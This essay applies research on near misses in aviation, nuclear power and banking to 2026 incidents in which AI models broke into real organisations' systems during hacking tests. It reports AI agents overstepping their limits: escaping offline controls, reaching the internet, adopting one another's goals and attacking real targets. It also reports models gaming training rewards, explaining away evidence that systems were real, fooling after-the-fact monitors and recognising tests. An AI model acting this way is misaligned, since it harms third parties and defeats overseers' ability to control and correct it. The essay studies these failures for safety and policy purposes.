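The Atlantis flight was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from such events because they count them as successes and so feel safer.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk people feel. A lucky escape can make a danger feel smaller even when the calculated chance of harm is the same.

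Suppose foam breaks off in ten of a shuttle's first hundred flights, and each strike has a one in ten chance of destroying the craft. The shuttle has a 35% chance of surviving all ten strikes. If it did, managers who count only outcomes would see a hundred successes and miss how lucky they had been, which a count of the strikes would show. The next hundred flights would still have a 63% chance of including at least one disaster.

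Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret them. In a later paper on hazards such as hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*). A homeowner whose house came through a storm untouched may ignore the next warning, while one whose tree fell just short of the bedroom will probably evacuate when the next one comes.

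Airlines show the same pattern. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether American airlines could keep getting safer now that accidents are too rare to teach them much. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of serious risk.

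*Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (Claims Journal, 2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They paid much less attention to planes rolling on the runway when they should have been standing still, which had not yet caused an accident. Madsen thinks airlines still pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, so firms in other industries probably overlook more of them.

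Near misses encouraged risk-taking in the rover experiment but sometimes led to improvements at airlines. The most likely explanation is that airlines already know how dangerous ice on a wing is and have staff whose job is to examine incidents, whereas the participants in the experiment decided on the spot. Neither advantage helps much against a danger that has never caused an accident, such as a permanent loss of human control to AI.

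### A test case: AI models that entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies received several warnings at once. Anthropic's alignment assessment from that September describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises against invented targets. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it open.

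Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models, had built these exercises, and Meta and Google had similar incidents in its tests. The OpenAI case was more serious because its AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| Company | How it came to recognise the problem | First public account | What it said it changed |
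|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A security alert on 19 July, after earlier signs | 21 July | Isolation, monitoring, escalation rules; paused some training |
| Anthropic | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July | Isolation, monitoring, rules for outside testers; paused some tests and training |
| Meta | Irregular notified the companies affected in late July | 5 August | Said it was investigating |
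| Google | Irregular notified the companies affected in late July | 18 September | Testing procedures |

The incidents did limited harm, and the companies could stop the models and repair the faults. The incidents also involved the hazard that matters most here, AI systems going beyond what people have allowed. If firms act on small failures at all, they should have acted on these.

### Noticing: the records existed, but few people looked

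Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, it had found three incidents among about 141,000 test runs. The earliest was from April, and the evidence had been in the company's records for months.

In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

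The three organisations affected by the first incidents had not raised the alarm either. Anthropic could initially reach two of them, and neither had detected the intrusion. An organisation that does not know of a harm cannot sue over it or warn others, so neither liability nor market punishment could have prompted the correction.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The people who led the security response in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

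That decision looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time, since most alerts in a busy computer system are harmless. But it fits the research on near misses. The agents had done no visible damage, so their behaviour was easy to treat as a nuisance.

### Finding the cause: a bad setup or a bad model?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intend. The models had written that they believed they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. In September, after closer study, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

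Closing the open connection is enough only if it was the whole problem. If the model was also at fault, it may do something similar wherever another safeguard fails. Anthropic reran the worst case with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google, by contrast, did not consider its model's behaviour misaligned, and that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. But one of Anthropic's models also stopped on its own, and when Anthropic restarted that run from various points, the model usually carried on with the attack. Google's explanation may be correct, but a model that stopped in the original runs might not stop reliably.

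OpenAI found several causes of the incident. Its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and they adopted goals from one another. Some had been rewarded in training for getting results by unintended means. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation on the same day as OpenAI's account.

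Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its worst case. It had described milder forms of both faults in documents published with earlier models, so it knew about the problems but had underestimated how serious they were.

### Changing practice: a narrow repair and a broad one

OpenAI's first repair failed within days. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had taken down an internal service, the security team closed one route the agents had used and removed some exposed credentials. It later rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. The team had repaired the visible damage but did not know why the agents had behaved as they did.

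The second response was much broader. OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly and now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It already had such a monitoring system before the incident but had not used it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

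OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would probably have changed the outcome in June, if the alert had been classed as severe. The rule will also cause unnecessary stops. If one alert a year is real and staff fail to clear four harmless ones each month, they will stop work unnecessarily 48 times for each serious incident they prevent, so a firm in a hurry will be tempted to relax the rule.

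Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped running hacking tests on unreleased models and paused its riskier training for several weeks. The company built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the model cannot reach the internet, and to tell the model exactly what it may attack. Most of the work has since resumed under the new rules.

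The new protections have gaps. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards, on its worst incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Real-time monitors did much better, but the result shows that an explanation that misled the company in July could also mislead its software.

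Anthropic also built a simulation of the worst case to test other models:

| Model | Share of simulated runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5, a newer model | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model | 33% |

The newer models are clearly better, though a third is still a high rate. The figures do not show how often the newer models would attack a real system, because the test deliberately provokes bad behaviour and they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation. The improvement is also not evidence that Anthropic learned from these incidents, because it says it had not been tracking this kind of biased reasoning closely until it analysed them.

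There is better evidence that Anthropic had acted on earlier small failures. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. These steps were expensive, and Anthropic took them without a disaster forcing it to. But it acknowledges that it overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by outside companies, and that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

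### Keeping the change when rivals are moving

Competition makes the last step the hardest to judge. A firm may drop a safeguard to give users what they want, as one of Anthropic's decisions shows. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when it can finish a task only by breaking the rules, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that version.

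The case for the exercises was weak at the time, and the company suspected that they made the model lazy. It now believes that removing them was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. It says that it will not accept such a compromise in more powerful models. But nobody at the company thought that removing the exercises meant accepting a serious danger. A firm can easily accept a small loss of safety in exchange for a product that people prefer when the loss falls within the normal variation between models.

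OpenAI slowed down more than the others. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold and delayed a new model called Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

The incident was only part of the reason OpenAI acted. The company had judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its existing policy required a pause at that level. It said that the new safeguards were not a direct response to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent. That policy might have led OpenAI to act even without a warning failure.

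Companies can withdraw such commitments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, and weakened that promise in February 2026. The change reflected a worry that if one company paused alone, others would go ahead. The same pressure makes individual firms carry on in the racing models.

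Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the company's pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that a pause should last as long as it takes to meet a reasonable standard of safety. According to the same article, market pressure will affect how long such efforts last. In late August, OpenAI reported that it was slowly resuming some research under the new controls. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company resumes because it has finished the safety work or because of market pressure.

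Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, reports OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Early warnings or repeated ones?

An optimist can say the system worked. The failures happened in tests, and the companies had not yet released some of the models involved. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, and both companies made expensive changes without waiting for customers to leave or for a rival to go bankrupt. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then revealed further problems and introduced a new process for reporting them internally. Firms can evidently learn from failures faster than the market removes the firms that fail.

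Four leading companies all let their models break into real systems, and some had ignored earlier signs. This gives some support to pessimists, but most of the incidents show a weakness the companies shared, partly because they used the same tester, rather than a failure to learn from one another. Anthropic's first known case dates from January and Google's cases from May, before anybody had disclosed anything. The clearest failure to learn was inside OpenAI, where the agents went back online within days of a repair.

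The optimistic reading also depends on disclosure, which was uneven. OpenAI gave its first account quickly, but *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing calls for it to say more. The full report came five weeks later. *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly when Irregular informed it in late July. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. It had told the affected companies, but outside researchers could not examine the incidents until they became public.

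### What one firm can correct, and what it cannot

A firm can correct a fault in its own systems within weeks once its leaders take the fault seriously, but it is much less able to slow down alone for long. Anthropic says it has slowed down internally, but that slowing the whole field requires governments and rival companies to reach an agreement that others can verify. It favours such an agreement, and TechSpot reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all supported calls for a slowdown. Their support suggests that they do not expect companies' separate decisions to be enough.

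The industry fixed the shared fault faster than it could have changed the pace of development. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the supplier, Irregular, said it had fixed all the known problems weeks before Google's public confirmation. That repair protected several companies at once, and none of them lost a competitive advantage. Rivals have much less reason to copy a safeguard that delays their products. Of the four companies, only OpenAI is known to have held back a new model.

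Governments responded quickly, but mostly with questions and proposals. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reports that a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill. California's existing law did not cover the OpenAI incident. The White House accord that followed in September has no penalties.

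The White House also invited the companies to discuss voluntary cybersecurity tests for advanced models. Officials said the tests would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI expects such models to match the abilities of its own systems soon. A company can pause a model that it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it.

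## Learning without a disaster

The AI companies that tightened their testing in 2026 did so after their models had broken into real systems. Nobody could correct a permanent loss of human control afterward, so people would have to learn about it without living through it. Airlines and nuclear plants have long faced a smaller version of this problem, because they cannot deliberately crash planes or melt reactor cores to study accidents or train staff.

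### Stories, simulators and imagination

The organisational theorist Karl Weick (1987), in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, argued that accidents happen when a technology becomes more complex than the people who run it can understand. People normally learn to understand it through trial and error. Where an error could kill hundreds, Weick proposed that they learn instead from stories, simulations, imagination and other people's experience. An air traffic controller who tells a trainee how two planes nearly collided can pass on details that a manual leaves out, such as how normal everything looked a minute earlier.

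Simulation can even prepare people for something that nobody has done before. About two weeks before the first Moon landing, NASA's instructors set off an obscure computer alarm during a rehearsal. The flight controllers called off the simulated landing, which was a mistake because the computer was still doing its essential work. They then wrote down the right response to every alarm of that kind. During the real descent, similar alarms sounded several times, and the controllers quickly told the astronauts to carry on. The rehearsal worked because the instructors understood the computer well enough to make it fail realistically.

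March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, examined how organisations learn from events they have seen once or never. Some study a single event in detail and from many points of view. Others treat what nearly happened as if it had happened, or work out the consequences of events they have only imagined. March and colleagues distinguish between agreeing on a lesson and getting it right. They do not claim that any of these methods guarantees valid knowledge, or even the organisation's survival.

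Investigators who study one accident in detail tend to produce more explanations than they can test with that accident alone. If ten things were unusual on the day of an explosion, they may all settle on the wrong one. Near misses are ambiguous too. March and colleagues observe that when a pilot avoids a collision, it is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them.

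Imagining what could go wrong fails as a way to learn when people leave out a cause. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails in one emergency out of 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one emergency out of a million. But if one emergency in 1,000 involves a fire that disables all three, they fail together in about one emergency out of 1,000. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the seal around some cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and the operators had to improvise another way to cool it.

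### Learning from other firms' failures

A firm can also learn from another firm's failure. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, tested whether this helped American commercial banks survive. They found that banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from outright failures. One likely reason is that banks can copy what a recovering bank did. Banks also learned more from local cases than from distant ones, probably because the circumstances were more like their own. They learned equally from the failures and near-failures of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mostly made home loans.

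This is better news for individual banks than for the banking system. If every bank in a region copies the same remedy, they may all end up holding the same kind of loan, and one shock could then hurt them all.

Firms also cannot learn from failures they never hear about. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains that the firms people can observe are mostly survivors, which leads to false beliefs about good management. Suppose 100 firms take a gamble in which 20 lose everything and 80 earn 15%, while 100 cautious firms earn 5%. The gamblers lose 8% on average, but anyone who looks only at the surviving firms will think the gamble earns three times as much as caution.

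Industries can correct this bias by deliberately studying failures. Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in 33 industry histories, as described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2000). They found that individual firms sometimes learned from another firm's failure, and that a failure could also change a whole industry's practices.

### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

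The American nuclear industry began to share information about its failures systematically only after the Three Mile Island accident, which such sharing might have prevented. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake at full power. The warning did not reach Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. In March 1979, the operators there made that mistake, and about half the core melted.

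Plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year. INPO collects reports of unusual events from every American nuclear plant, picks out the important ones and tells the other plants what to change. Its inspectors, some on loan from other operators, then check whether plants have made the changes. INPO also grades each plant and tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare, but it keeps the grades from the public.

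Operators cooperate because they expect one serious accident to bring new rules, closures and public hostility for all of them. Suppose there are 50 operators, and an accident at any plant would cost each of them $500 million. One operator spends $1 million on describing an embarrassing mistake to the others, which lowers the chance of an accident at each of the other 49 by 0.01 percentage points. Its expected loss falls by $2.45 million (49 × 0.0001 × $500 million), so sharing pays. If an accident hurt only the operator that had it, sharing would not reduce this operator's expected loss, and it would keep the $1 million.

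A shared loss can thus encourage firms to share lessons, but it does not stop careless firms from outgrowing careful ones. A firm gives up little by sharing a lesson, which can make every other plant safer. It gives up much more by slowing down alone, and removes only its own part of the danger.

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979, but federal rules also became stricter, so not all of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO did not catch every problem either. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold back the pressure. The industry had known about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s.

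Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping each other, but AI companies compete directly. Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, leading developers agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the agreement gave nobody INPO's power to inspect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how competition limits what companies share. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It may have been right, since faster rivals could also increase the danger, but other companies and the public could not learn from what it removed.

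### Making it safe to report a mistake

Aviation had a communication failure much like the one before Three Mile Island. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

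The FAA responded by inviting people to report such events. Many pilots did not trust it enough to report their own violations, because it also punishes pilots who break its rules. NASA, which cannot punish them, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics tell NASA in their own words what happened, what led up to it and how they responded. NASA removes the names before adding a report to its database. The FAA may not use a report against the person who sent it, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA will also usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation, but not a deliberate one, if the person reported it within ten days.

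People have sent in roughly two million reports. These are useful for finding hazards that nobody was looking for, because the sender does not have to fit the event into a category. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a hazard is. One airport may have twice as many reports as another because it is twice as dangerous, or because a local campaign encouraged pilots to report.

### Thousands of close approaches over Washington

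On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and American Airlines flight 5342 collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. There had been many warnings. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 1,000 feet of an aeroplane 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. Pilots and controllers had also reported close calls, some on the approach to the runway where flight 5342 was about to land.

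The collision was partly caused by the small vertical gap between the helicopter route and the approach path to the runway. A helicopter flying at the route's 200-foot limit over the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane approaching that runway. Helicopter pilots assumed that the limit kept them clear of aeroplanes, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that. The collision happened at 278 feet, 78 feet above the limit.

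NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route first among the causes, together with its failure to review the route and the available data. The FAA's own rules required an annual review, but it could produce no record of one for Washington. According to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA also had not acted on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators.

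No organisation put the evidence together. The NTSB lists poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor, and says the army should have identified the danger from helicopters flying too high. It also recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Without a definition, nobody can say how many close encounters are too many, so the number can rise for years without anyone having to respond.

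Routine also made warnings easier to miss. Controllers at the airport relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, and this had worked thousands of times. Homendy explains that such success makes a controller slower to notice the exception. The automatic collision alarm was little help because, according to research, 81–87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the crash, the alarm was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions.

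The FAA restricted helicopter flights immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks later. The data would have justified the same change at any time in the previous seven years. The reports had revealed the hazard, but nobody had both the duty to examine them and the authority to close the route despite the inconvenience to its users.

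### What an AI test can miss

AI developers learn a great deal from artificial situations. In an evaluation, they give a model tasks and measure what it can do or chooses to do. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave. In a staged exercise, developers create a realistic problem and observe how the model or the people supervising it respond.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not examine its training data or internal workings, failed. Exercises like this measure how well auditors can find a fault, which ordinary audits cannot do because nobody knows what they missed. But these teams knew there was a fault to find, and such exercises can only test for faults that somebody has already thought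 of.

Models that recognise tests are a more basic problem. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real high-stakes situations. If it treats tests as real, 1,000 tests will almost certainly expose it. If it recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it has about a 61% chance of passing all 1,000. If it recognises every test, more tests of the same kind will not expose it. Developers can make tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition inside the model, but they cannot be sure how often they have succeeded.

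Training can also spoil a test by teaching a model what testers want to see. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at passing the tests.

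Some tests become too easy. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The models had by then passed most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim.

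### Low risk, for now

Later in the year, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

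If a model is safe only because it cannot do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. The evidence from July is therefore of little use for judging a model released a year later. The company would need evidence that the new model would not try to cause harm, or that safeguards would stop it, and METR found these parts of the case weak.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one of its arguments against hidden misalignment. But it lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, which would make earlier models a poor guide. It also accepts that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may conceal abilities. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already warned that Anthropic's evaluations might not reveal misaligned reasoning.

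A company may also pass a warning point without noticing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold gives little warning if experts with access to the company's private data cannot agree whether a model has crossed it.

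These reviews have limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Still, Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering records for METR, so outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion.

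### What AI companies have to report

Reporting laws could stop companies from keeping such discoveries to themselves. Three of the laws described earlier require incident reporting.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
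| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |

These laws mostly concern serious harm, whereas aviation's reporting system collects events that caused little or no harm. One important exception is that SB 53 requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The rule therefore leaves out a great deal, including the break-in by OpenAI's models that Pho described, which is the kind of warning regulators most need to hear about.

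The public cannot yet judge how well the California system works, because the state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027. Ziosi and co-authors want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how to sort reports by urgency as an open question, and after the Washington collision it looks like the crucial one. California may strengthen the law, as OpenAI has asked it to. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

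Aviation's system would be hard to copy exactly. Thousands of pilots fly similar planes, so a report without a name protects the sender. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, so a description of the model would often identify the company. Protection might work better for individual employees, who could report a problem that their managers had dismissed.

Protecting those who report failures also conflicts with making firms pay damages. Under Weil's proposal, a company whose AI causes a small but revealing failure could owe billions in punitive damages, which gives it equally strong reasons to prevent such failures and to hide them. Aviation's rules suggest a compromise. A law could shield companies that promptly report harmless near misses, leave them fully liable when somebody gets hurt, and punish concealment more heavily than the failure itself. The shield should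 not excuse a company that repeatedly reports the same fault without repairing it.

### Looking for a danger with no precedent

Vicarious learning and mutual inspection mostly spread lessons that somebody has already learned. INPO could have told the operators at Three Mile Island about the stuck valve in Ohio, but only because that valve had stuck first. These methods can prevent a failure from being repeated, which is very valuable for harms that a society can survive, but they give no protection against a catastrophe that is irreversible the first time it happens.

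Incident reports can reveal new kinds of problems, as long as people may report whatever puzzles them. An engineer might notice that AI systems from two companies have started to approve each other's mistakes, years before the problem has a legal name. But people can report only what has already begun to happen, so the reports help with an unprecedented catastrophe only if its early stages are visible.

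People can use calculation and simulation to study a disaster that has never happened. Physicists could study whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere without exploding one, because they had a good theory of the reactions involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI models will behave, or of how an economy would work once they ran most of it. Tests can still uncover surprises, and a bad result is strong evidence of danger, but a good result is much weaker evidence of safety because it covers only the situations that somebody thought to create.

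A gradual loss of human control may be easier to rehearse than a sudden one. A bank could switch off its lending AI for one day each quarter and count how many decisions its staff can still make. If they make 90% of the usual number one year and 70% the next, the bank can see the decline in skill while it still has time to hire and train people. The drills would disrupt four of about 250 working days a year, or 1.6%. A bank under pressure from its rivals might not accept even that, so a regulator would probably have to require every bank to run the drills.

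One day without AI is an easy test, because staff can put off the hard cases and every other firm's systems are still running. Longer exercises across many firms would be more realistic, and British banks and regulators already rehearse major disruptions together in an exercise called SIMEX. Even a good drill could miss an AI system that accepted a temporary shutdown and resisted only a permanent one.
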